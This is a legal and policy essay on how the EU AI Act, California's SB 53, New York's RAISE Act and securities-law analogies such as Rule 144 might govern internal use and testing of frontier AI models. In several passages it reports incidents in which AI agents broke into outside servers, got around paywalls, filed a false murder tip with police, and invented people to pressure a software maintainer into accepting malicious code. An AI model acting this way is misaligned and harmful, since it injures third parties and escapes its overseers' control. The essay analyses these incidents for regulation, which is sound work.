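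Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), together with cases in which Claude had run commands on other people's servers or got around restrictions to get data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. That description seems right for the tip, but only because the police filtered it out, and a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

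The tip also shows a limit of any rule that covers only frontier models. Haiku 4.5 was not close to the frontier in July 2026, and it needed no special ability to fill in a form.

### An outside evaluator loses control

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, and developers let it switch off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

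In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The actions took place between July 25 and July 28. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Before publishing, the institute notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with the platform to warn the users the agent had contacted.

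Giving AISI the models was external deployment, so there were two kinds of leakage. Anthropic and OpenAI first extended access to an organisation that could plausibly fend for itself, and agents then acted on people who had not consented. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. An exemption for skilled evaluators would therefore need conditions on both containment and the information developers give them.

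### How long outsiders waited

| Incident | Setting | Happened | Operator detected it | Victim learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal testing, OpenAI | From July 9 | July 19 | By July 16, from its own monitoring | July 16; OpenAI's role July 21 |
| Three organisations | Internal testing, Anthropic | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two that Anthropic reached | July 30 |
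| Medicare portal | Internal training or testing, OpenAI | June 19 | By August 12 | September 11 | By September 24 |
| Philadelphia police site | Internal testing, Anthropic | July 18 | Within about two months | About two months later | October 9 |
| Open-source project on GitHub | Outside evaluator, AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | Before AISI published | August |

Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, was the only breached organisation in the table known to have detected the intrusion without help. Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached learned of their breaches from the developer. Outsiders can observe actions in principle, but many will not, so a rule that depended on complaints from victims would miss a large share of cases.

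Late discovery was common beyond these five incidents. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, Newsroom America, 2026). Some had received only what OpenAI calls "agent spam", unwanted posts that the site's owner may have to clean up. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach remains the most severe case OpenAI has identified.

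Nearly all the documented actions come from testing or training, so a law based on internal deployment might not cover them. Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment excludes tools still in development, so OpenAI could argue that a law using it did not cover the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. A duty that depends on leakage should apply to any model the developer runs, at any stage of development.

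Testing looks worse partly because developers have searched their test records so thoroughly, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents but not the tests that went wrong, so one might expect it to have noticed comparable incidents in daily work sooner. Tests also combine hard tasks with weak safeguards. When OpenAI reran the hacking test with the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

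Operational use still needs attention. Anthropic's October report covers internal use as well as evaluations. The Medicare agent was doing the kind of research an employee might routinely request. Anthropic argued in September that its earlier incidents were unlikely to recur when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare breach shows that an ordinary task can also lead to a cyberattack, at least with another company's model.

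### Findings

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses, which had always existed, while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to them and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

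The findings had effects without anyone outside having to receive the models or anything the models had made. The government announced the discoveries on December 2. Three agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin rose by about 3% on the day of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures was affected.

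Before December 2, the public had no official warning of the weaknesses. The companies still have not named the algorithms or said exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate a delay like those in the table. The companies have a good reason to withhold their methods, which could help attackers. Withholding the dates is harder to justify on that ground, although the dates might reveal how quickly the models work.

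Silence about the algorithms hurts defenders less than one might expect, because the companies recommend the same remedy for everyone, moving to the post-quantum standards. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not plan to finish their own moves until the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Organisations with old equipment and few engineers will probably need longer.

Discovering a weakness can lead to leakage because it creates something new to steal. An attacker who would otherwise have had to find the weakness unaided could instead bribe an employee or break into a laboratory. A person may be able to carry the central idea of a mathematical attack in their head, whereas the weights of a frontier model fill a large amount of storage. The weaknesses did exist before any model found them, and the companies correctly point out that early discovery gives defenders time to act and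 that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. These are good reasons to do the research, but the findings can still be stolen.

A finding matters in this way only if outsiders depend on the system it concerns. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both. Publication probably made people safer, since engineers now know about the problem with HAWK before they rely on it.

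### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer never releases an internal model but uses it to write nine-tenths of the code in a public chatbot. The model affects every user of the chatbot, so on a literal reading this is leakage.

One could object that products reach the public even when the means of making them stay private. Mars sells chocolate bars all over the world without turning its privately held shares into a public offering. If the chatbot is defective, product liability and negligence law can deal with the defect, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

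That answer is sufficient for code that a competent person has read and understood. It is weaker where the internal model also reviews the code, because a blind spot that leads the model to write a flaw could also make it miss the flaw in review. It is weakest where the model has helped train the chatbot, since nobody can read a set of weights as they would read a program. Tests before release help, unless the internal model wrote or graded those too. The share of the work the model did is therefore a poor measure of risk. A developer whose staff check all of the model's code may create less risk than one that uses the model for a tenth of the work and checks none of it. Both cases are leakage, but where someone independent has checked the work, the exposure may be too slight to justify new duties.

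The second case concerns data that flows inwards. Suppose an internal model reads customers' private conversations to look for signs of abuse. The customers are outsiders, but reading alone fits none of the five kinds because nothing has left the company. If the model then wrongly closes a customer's account, that decision is an output. Privacy law already governs what a company may do with customers' conversations, whether an employee, a simple filter or a frontier model reads them.

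Access to private data can make a leak worse. On September 25, OpenAI said that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI's agents had also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*; Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). Even if a hosting site deletes an image, copies that other people saved may remain. Anthropic, by contrast, had run the cybersecurity tests it reported on in July on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. Its models harmed three other organisations but had no customer data to leak. To judge how bad a leak could be, a regulator would need to know what a model can read as well as which outside systems it can reach.

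## What current AI law says about internal use

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose duties on companies that build frontier models. The two state laws have provisions on internal use, but the articles of the AI Act do not. Whether the Act covers a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face therefore depends on definitions borrowed from product safety law. The European Commission may soon have to choose an interpretation, because it is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

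### The scope of the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model itself, while an AI system combines a model with other components, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, covers providers who place systems on the EU market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the market.

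| Provision | Content | Bearing on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 3(9) and 3(10), "placing on the market" | First supply of a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market, "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free | Disputed |
| Article 3(11), "putting into service" | Supply of a system to a user for first use, or "for own use in the Union" | Seems to cover internal systems, but does not mention models |
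| Article 2(1)(c) | Covers providers and users outside the EU if a system's output is used in the EU | May cover an internal system running abroad |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | Excludes some research use |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except testing "in real world conditions" | Excludes much internal testing |
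| Recital 97 | Treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service | May cover internal models |

A recital is part of a law's preamble. It helps courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

The EU amended the Act on July 8, 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, without changing the wording of either research exclusion. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems the next day.

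### The argument for covering internal deployment

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act covers most internal deployment. Its simplest argument is that a developer can supply a system for its "own use". An American developer does this in the EU if it lets staff in its European office work with an internal coding system. The Act's definition of an AI system does not require the users to be customers. Even if all the users are in America, Article 2(1)(c) could apply when they send the system's research results to European colleagues who use them.

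That would bring internal systems within the Act, but it would achieve little for frontier models. The most important duties for these models are to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these duties apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 2 does not mention putting models into service, so a developer could accept everything in the previous paragraph and still deny that it owes any of these duties for an internal model.

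Pistillo's answer depends on Recital 97:

1. A frontier model is of little use inside a company until the developer connects it to tools, code and permissions, which makes it part of a system.
2. Making that system available to staff puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that its provider has built into a system and put into service counts as placed on the market.
4. So the developer owes the duties that apply to models.

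Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have a strange result, because the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones.

Step 3 is the weak point because it relies on a recital. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, Pistillo rejects a wider research exemption suggested by Recital 109 because a recital cannot override an article. A developer could use the same rule against step 3 and argue that the omission of putting models into service from Article 2 was deliberate. The best reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, whereas Recital 109 would remove a condition that Article 2(6) imposes. That reply seems right, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

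Recital 97 also limits the duties, which do not apply if the developer uses its model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model does reach the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

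This test is close to the idea of leakage, though the Commission does not use the term. A model that writes most of a public chatbot's code is arguably essential to the chatbot, and a model that closes customers' accounts may affect their rights. A model that only designs experiments is harder to classify, since the results might or might not shape the next product. The FAQ does not explain how much a product must depend on a model before the model is "essential", and the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding.

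### Research and testing

Pistillo reads the scientific research exclusion narrowly. The exclusion covers only what a provider "specifically" developed for the "sole" purpose of scientific research, and Recital 25 keeps other systems within the Act even if researchers use them. A general-purpose model that also writes product code would not qualify.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It treats product-oriented research, which can involve full-scale production, as a separate category. By analogy, using AI to speed up work on the next commercial model is product-oriented, so the research exclusion does not cover it. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion and would reserve the exclusion for work such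 as building deliberately flawed models to study them.

A developer's lawyers would rather compare the AI Act's research exclusion with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work, as Pistillo mentions in a footnote. But REACH is probably the better guide, because it distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, as the AI Act does. The exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers "AI systems or AI models", so a developer might also put a general-purpose model into a system built only for research and claim the exclusion for the system. Pistillo treats whether this would work as an open question.

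Article 2(8) depends on timing instead of purpose. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, reads it as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the Act would not apply to training a model or experimenting with it, but would apply once staff started using it in their work.

This reading gives odd results when applied to the events of 2026. It would cover Claude Mythos Preview from February, when Anthropic opened the model to its staff, if some of them used it in the EU. It would probably not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI was testing that model and never meant to release it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, was already on sale. If it was on sale in the EU too, Anthropic could not rely on an exclusion for work done before a model reaches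 the market. The Act would then apply more easily to the model that filled in a police form than to the one that took over a server. These are inferences that neither Pistillo nor the Commission has endorsed.

### When a model escapes from a test

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argued in October that the research exclusion put the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic outside the Act. One objection is that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

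One possible reading is that the exclusion depends on what the developer planned. The drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on patients. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, suggests that technical checks unrelated to a tool's clinical purpose may still count as development. OpenAI and Anthropic planned contained tests, so on this reading they keep the exclusion.

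The other reading is based on what happened. Claude broke into real companies over a live connection, so the conditions were real-world whatever Anthropic's staff believed. This reading stretches the word "testing" a little, since nobody meant to test anything on those companies' systems. But it gives developers a reason to check their containment before a test starts, while developers who don't check benefit under the first reading.

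Politicians and campaigners also disagree about whether the Act needs changing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said it would need updating if the exclusion turned out to be that broad. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said in June that the Act needed no update for agents because it is technology-neutral, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Technology neutrality does not resolve this problem, which is about when the Act starts to apply and would arise with any technology.

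The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo, who leaves testing before deployment outside the Act. It could also leave little for the exclusion to cover, because if testing a model can place it on the market, hardly any testing happens before that point. The Commission would have to explain how the OpenAI and Anthropic tests differed from ordinary ones. The most natural explanation is that the models reached outsiders, which would make leakage the legal boundary.

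A more modest theory relies on a provider's duty to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This duty appears in the Act's rules for the most capable models and in the Code of Practice that developers can follow to show compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The theory works best for a model that later goes on sale. It is less convincing for a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell and has since deactivated, because OpenAI can argue that the Act never covered it.

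The EU Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply before a model reaches the market, but the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), found no significant explanation in the final 2025 guidelines.

### The Commission's inquiry

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

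By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, its first regulatory step under the Act. According to Constantin, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. On security, the AI Office asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The European Commission reports that the Act's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents.

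Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. This had not changed when Stanciuc wrote on December 6, so the Commission had not yet committed to any of the theories above.

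The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. They may well have, since an incident that became public around the start of September involved OpenAI's models and a German website. But the Act does not automatically cover a test run outside the EU because a victim is in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) requires that someone use the system's output in the EU, and the owner of a hacked website does not use an attack in any ordinary sense. The provision fits shared research results much better than intrusions.

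### California and New York

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and RAISE in December. Kwon and Casper analysed both laws in January 2026 and found their provisions on internal use nearly identical. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and both require a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying one. Under that definition, Anthropic did not deploy Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only its staff could use it.

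Those six weeks would still matter under both laws. A large frontier developer, a class that the statutes define by size, must:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- state in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use;
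- send the regulator a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter.

The state laws impose some duties for both internal and external use, but require the public report only for external deployment. This structure is more useful than the EU's, where a model is either covered by the Act or not, and the dispute is over whether it is covered. But the state duties concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply fully and have no reason to mention an agent that sends false tips to the police.

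Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for leaving "extensively" undefined. It could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, or how far the company relies on its work. The complaint is fair, but the word appears only in the duty to review assessments at the time of a decision, and the framework has to address internal use of any extent. Some internal use would also be extensive by any sensible measure, such as Anthropic staff's heavy use of the unreleased model that Axios calls "Model 2".

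"Use" may be harder to apply than "extensively". OpenAI could argue that testing the research model behind the Hugging Face breach was not using it. Applying the state laws would then involve the same difficulty as applying the AI Act, which is deciding where testing ends and use begins.

Unlike California's SB 53, RAISE requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. From this statement, the regulator learns which companies to watch but not which models they run internally. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 protects employees who report safety concerns, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in RAISE.

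### Federal proposals and export controls

Kwon and Casper also examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, including those for unreleased models. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment by developers who don't comply, and the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that used its model only internally could refuse the request without violating the ban.

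The Securities Act also relies on a ban, on unregistered sales, which works well because an issuer raises money from its shares only by selling them. But a developer can benefit greatly from a model without releasing it, by having it write code or help train a successor. A rule for internal models would need a sanction that applies even if the model is never released, such as a fine or an order to stop using it.

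Export controls can already reach internal use, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic applied to the company's own foreign employees. But the order regulated who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to address what the models might do to outsiders.

### Three gaps, a year later

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws. It is often unclear whether the laws cover internal systems. Assessments happen at fixed points even though the systems keep changing. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

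The scope of the EU's AI Act remains uncertain. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the research exclusions unchanged. The Commission has remarked that testing might count as market placement, but this doesn't settle the question. Lagodinsky told MLex that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty".

Timing also remains a problem. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. No single change is large enough to report under the company's own criteria, yet by March the system is much more capable. The EU's Code of Practice handles this best because it calls for a new assessment when a model gets more computing power or more tools. But the developer decides whether a change undermines its earlier safety case.

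OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports Kwon and Casper here. The complex cheating behind the Hugging Face breach became more common during a training run, before there was a finished model to assess. Quarterly summaries would not have helped much either. A summary for April to June might have included the warning sign an OpenAI team saw in late May, but it could easily have reached a regulator after the July breach.

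Regulators' lack of information has changed more. Kwon and Casper saw a circular problem, in which a regulator can demand documents only from companies it already knows are covered, but needs those documents to find out which companies are covered. The AI Office has shown that this is less serious for frontier models than it sounds. Few companies can build them, so the office can ask each one how it contains its models, even if it doesn't know about any particular model. European Union implementing rules also cover how developers must give the Commission access to a model for evaluation, and the independent experts the Commission can appoint.

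Under the Code of Practice, developers must submit detailed reports only on models they place on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mostly sees a general description of the company's procedures. Requesting information from the developer may not help either, because the developer may not know the answer. OpenAI, for example, was slow to find its own breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and no information request could have revealed it sooner.

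### Purpose and conduct

A share buyer's purpose is hard to prove, so the SEC added conditions that an outsider can check, such as Rule 144's minimum holding period. The AI Act's research exclusions have no comparable conditions. Article 2(6) depends on why the developer built the model, and Article 2(8) depends on the stage of development. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law, but it does not require anyone to contain the model. Unless the exception for real-world testing covers accidents, the exclusion applies equally to a developer that tests on an isolated computer and one that leaves a route to the internet open.

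The purpose of an activity is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to test their models' hacking abilities, but outsiders were still harmed. Exclusions based on purpose or development stage are also easy to exploit. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* lists hypothetical ways to do so, including running a system offshore, feeding live data into a simulated environment and splitting a model across several systems.

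EU law already contains better approaches. Under REACH, work counts as scientific research only if it is done under controlled conditions, which the EU's chemicals agency explains as measures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. The AI Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a developer tests a system for a limited time, with safeguards, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The July amendments allow the AI Office to set up such a sandbox at EU level for some systems.

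A similar condition could apply to all testing of frontier models. The developer would keep the exclusion only while it restricted the model's connections to outside systems, monitored the tests as they ran and could stop them. This is an inference from the securities rules, and none of the authors above proposes it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have lost the exclusion in late May, when one of its agents reached the internet, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

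The main objection is that a developer could meet every condition and still fail to prevent harm. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which no checklist would have included. Regulation D excuses reasonable mistakes about whether a buyer is accredited. An AI rule could likewise spare a careful developer from fines, but the developer should still have to notify and compensate the victims, who suffer the same harm however careful it was.

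Some research also needs internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left it on in the exercise that went wrong in July. An evaluator doing such research could agree a plan with the regulator in advance, as participants in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes already must, and the plan could require the live monitoring that the institute lacked.

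## Restrictions that travel with the asset: resale rules and their AI counterpart

A privately sold share stays restricted if its first buyer resells it privately, and the restrictions end only when a holder meets the conditions for lifting them. A frontier model could carry a similar status, so that the same limits would apply to a partner who received it or a new version trained from it. But most of the models that reached outsiders in 2026 did so without anyone passing them on, and transfer rules alone cannot stop that.

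### The investor as underwriter

As the fund's quick resale showed, anyone who buys from an issuer in order to resell to the public counts as an underwriter under the Securities Act. That can include people who have never worked in finance. The SEC's *Revision of Rule 144, Rule 145 and Form 144* (1997) describes such buyers as "links in the chain" along which unregistered securities pass from the issuer to the public.

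The definition also gives the issuer a strong reason to care what its buyers do with their shares. Suppose a company sells shares to twenty buyers, and nineteen of them mean to keep them. If the twentieth bought in order to resell to the public, then under the traditional reading the company's whole sale involved a public offering, so the company lost its exemption too.

The Act contains no criteria for judging a buyer's intent, so for almost forty years lawyers and officials had to rely on indirect evidence. The Wheat Report (SEC, 1969) describes how badly this worked.

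Issuers asked each buyer to sign an "investment letter" stating that they meant to hold the shares. David Henkel, a New York lawyer quoted in the study, remarked that a letter the buyer did not live up to was "not worth the paper it is written on". A buyer who later wanted to sell had to show either an unexpected "change of circumstances" or that they had held the shares long enough, though no one could say how long that was. The SEC had ruled that one year was not enough on its own, and cautious lawyers waited two or three. A merger did not count as a change of circumstances, because shareholders should expect mergers, and neither did disappointing profits or a fall in the share price.

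The test also had little to do with the people the Act protects. In the study's example, A privately buys 50,000 shares, a tenth of the company, and B buys 5,000. A then suffers a change of circumstances and may sell all 50,000 to the public, with a paid sales effort and no disclosure. B, whose circumstances have not changed, may not sell even a few hundred. A's change of circumstances does not help the members of the public who buy A's shares knowing nothing about the company.

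SEC staff went further and treated all of a holder's shares as interchangeable, or "fungible". Someone who bought 10,000 shares on the open market and another 10,000 from the issuer a year later could not sell even the first lot ten days after the second purchase. Holders constantly wrote to the SEC for reassurance. The study examined about 500 of these requests from the last two months of 1968 and estimated that objective rules would have made 90% of them unnecessary. Enforcement was also harder because the staff had to prove intent even in flagrant cases.

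The SEC adopted Rule 144 in January 1972. Wachtell Lipton's *Rule 144* (1972), a law firm's memo to clients, said the rule fulfilled a basic part of the Wheat Report. Bloomenthal's *Rule 144, the SEC, and Restricted Securities* (1973) noted that the rule dropped the concept of fungibility and made proof of "investment intent" less important. A seller who meets the rule's conditions does not count as an underwriter, whatever they intended when they bought. Intent still matters only in exceptional cases, because the rule does not protect sellers who comply with it as part of a scheme to evade registration.

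### What Rule 144 requires

Rule 144 restricts resales by affiliates more than resales by other holders. An affiliate is a person who controls the issuer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. The rule limits an affiliate's sales of shares, even those bought on the open market. The SEC set out the conditions in force since 2008 in *Revisions to Rules 144 and 145* (2007).

| Condition | Affiliate | Anyone else |
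|---|---|---|
| Holding period for restricted securities | Six months if the company has had to file public reports for at least 90 days, otherwise one year | The same |
| Current public information about the company | Always | Only for a reporting company, and only until one year after purchase |
| Cap on shares sold in any three months | 1% of the class or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is greater | None |
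| Way of selling shares | Through ordinary brokers' transactions or close equivalents | Any |
| Notice to the SEC | If sales in three months exceed 5,000 shares or $50,000 | None |

Suppose a director who counts as an affiliate holds 3 million of a listed company's 50 million shares. One per cent of the class is 500,000 shares. In the past four weeks investors traded 620,000, 540,000, 700,000 and 580,000 shares, an average of 610,000 a week. The higher figure applies, so the director may sell 610,000 shares in three months. If trading continues at the same pace, the director needs five such periods to sell the whole holding, with 610,000 shares sold in each of the first four and 560,000 in the last. An outside investor who had held the same number of shares for a year could sell them all in one day. The cap keeps an insider's sales within the range of normal trading, which makes it hard to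 run a public offering through a broker.

The holding period started at two years in 1972, and the SEC cut it to one year in 1997 and to six months for reporting companies in 2008. The 1997 cut was meant to let companies raise money more cheaply. According to the SEC's final rule, companies had to sell restricted shares at a discount, generally 20–50% below the market price, to compensate buyers who could not resell them. The SEC judged from more than twenty years' experience that one year would still prevent indirect public offerings. In 2007 it decided that six months was "a reasonable indication" that an investor had taken on the economic risk. Companies that file no reports kept the one-year wait, so investors can resell sooner when a company discloses more.

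How long someone has held shares is imperfect evidence that they bore the risk of a loss, though. A holder can bet against the same company's shares, which offsets most of the loss if the price falls, and then wait out the six months. The SEC proposed not counting time when a holder had such a hedge. It dropped the idea after financial firms objected that tracing positions across many trading desks would need expensive software, but said it would reconsider if it saw abuse.

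A larger gap in Rule 144 is that it does not ensure that the eventual buyers are informed, though it is good at stopping an investor from acting as the issuer's conduit. Under the rule, the fund that bought a million shares in the earlier example would have had to wait a year instead of a week to resell them, because the company files no reports. After that, if the fund is not an affiliate, it could sell every share to the public, and Rule 144 would not require anyone to publish anything about the company.

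The SEC may loosen the rule again. Its 2026 agenda lists "Rule 144 Safe Harbor" as a planned proposal. A safe harbor guarantees legal protection to anyone who meets its conditions, and LexBlog's *What's New on the SEC Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as making that protection available in more cases. A 2021 proposal would have changed the holding period for some shares that investors get by converting other securities. In August, Lynn (2026), in *Back to School Edition*, expected the new proposal by October. Searches in early December found no sign that the SEC had issued it, but could have missed a recent release.

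### Duties on the issuer, institutional trading and sales abroad

Rule 144 is addressed to sellers. Rule 502(d), part of Regulation D, requires the issuer to take reasonable care that its buyers are not underwriters. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), an issuer can demonstrate this care by doing the following:

- It makes a reasonable inquiry into whether each buyer is buying for themselves or for others.
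- It tells each buyer in writing, before the sale, that the securities are unregistered and that reselling them requires registration or an exemption.
- It puts a legend on the certificate or equivalent document, which is a notice of the restrictions.

These steps are enough to show reasonable care, but an issuer may show it in other ways. The legend warns people of the restrictions, and the issuer or its agent, which keeps the register of owners, can enforce them by refusing to record a transfer that breaks them. Even when Rule 144 no longer restricts a share, the SEC leaves it to the issuer to remove the legend.

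Rule 144A allows holders to resell restricted securities to qualified institutional buyers, the large institutions described earlier, without any holding period. The seller must reasonably believe that the buyer qualifies and must take steps to make the buyer aware that the sale may rely on the rule. The securities stay restricted after the sale, so institutions can trade them among themselves for years without selling to the public.

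Regulation S, also in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), covers sales outside the United States, which do not need registration. Without limits on resale, an American company could sell shares to a foreign buyer who immediately sold them back to Americans. The regulation therefore restricts sales of American companies' unregistered shares to US buyers for six months or a year, depending on whether the company files reports. The company must also refuse to register transfers that break the rules. The shares count as restricted securities, even after one foreign holder resells them to another.

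### A restricted status for models

The design below is an inference from these rules and does not appear in any of the sources cited here. A frontier model would become restricted when its developer first ran it. The restriction would apply to the developer and to everyone who received the model, until the developer met the conditions for lifting it.

A partner that builds the model into a public chatbot would be in the fund's position, because it would link the developer to the public. A regulator should not have to find out what the partner intended when it signed the contract, so the law could treat any public offering of a restricted model as the developer's own release, with the same public obligations.

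The status is harder to define for a model than for a share, because people can copy a model, modify it or use it to train another. Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the answers of an old one. One possible scheme would be:

| What comes from a restricted model | Is it restricted? | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Continues from the original |
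| A fine-tuned variant | Yes | Restarts if the training adds abilities or weakens refusals |
| A distilled successor | Yes, if it has the abilities that made the original a frontier model | Starts afresh |
| A model trained partly on data that the original wrote or graded | Only if it is itself a frontier model | Starts afresh if restricted |
| Ordinary code or text | No | None |

Under Rule 144, an investor who exchanges one of a company's securities for another can often count the time they held the first toward the required holding period, because their money was at risk throughout. Safety tests don't carry over to a fine-tuned model in the same way, because a short period of extra training can remove the model's refusals and make the earlier tests unreliable.

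Developers would object that they fine-tune all the time, so restarting the holding period with each change would keep every model restricted forever. The old fungibility doctrine had a similar problem, because each new private purchase could restart the holding period for shares the holder already owned. A restart should therefore apply only to the new variant, and the previous version should keep the time already counted toward its holding period.

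Distilled successors are the hardest case. If every model that a restricted model helped to train also became restricted, the restrictions would soon cover nearly everything a developer made. A test based on a model's abilities would avoid this, but developers and regulators would argue about the measurements. Securities law offers little help because shares do not produce new, possibly more powerful shares.

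Ordinary code is unrestricted in this scheme because it cannot do what the model does. It can still be a form of leakage, so the developer would have to check it.

### Limits for each recipient

Before giving anyone access, the developer would find out who will use the model, for whom and on whose computers. It would then set out in writing what the recipient may not do, such as pass the model on, train another model on its answers, connect it to systems the agreement does not name, or keep it after an agreed date. The developer's own staff would have limits too. For example, a recruiter who uses the model to draft emails does not need it to have permission to run code on the company's servers.

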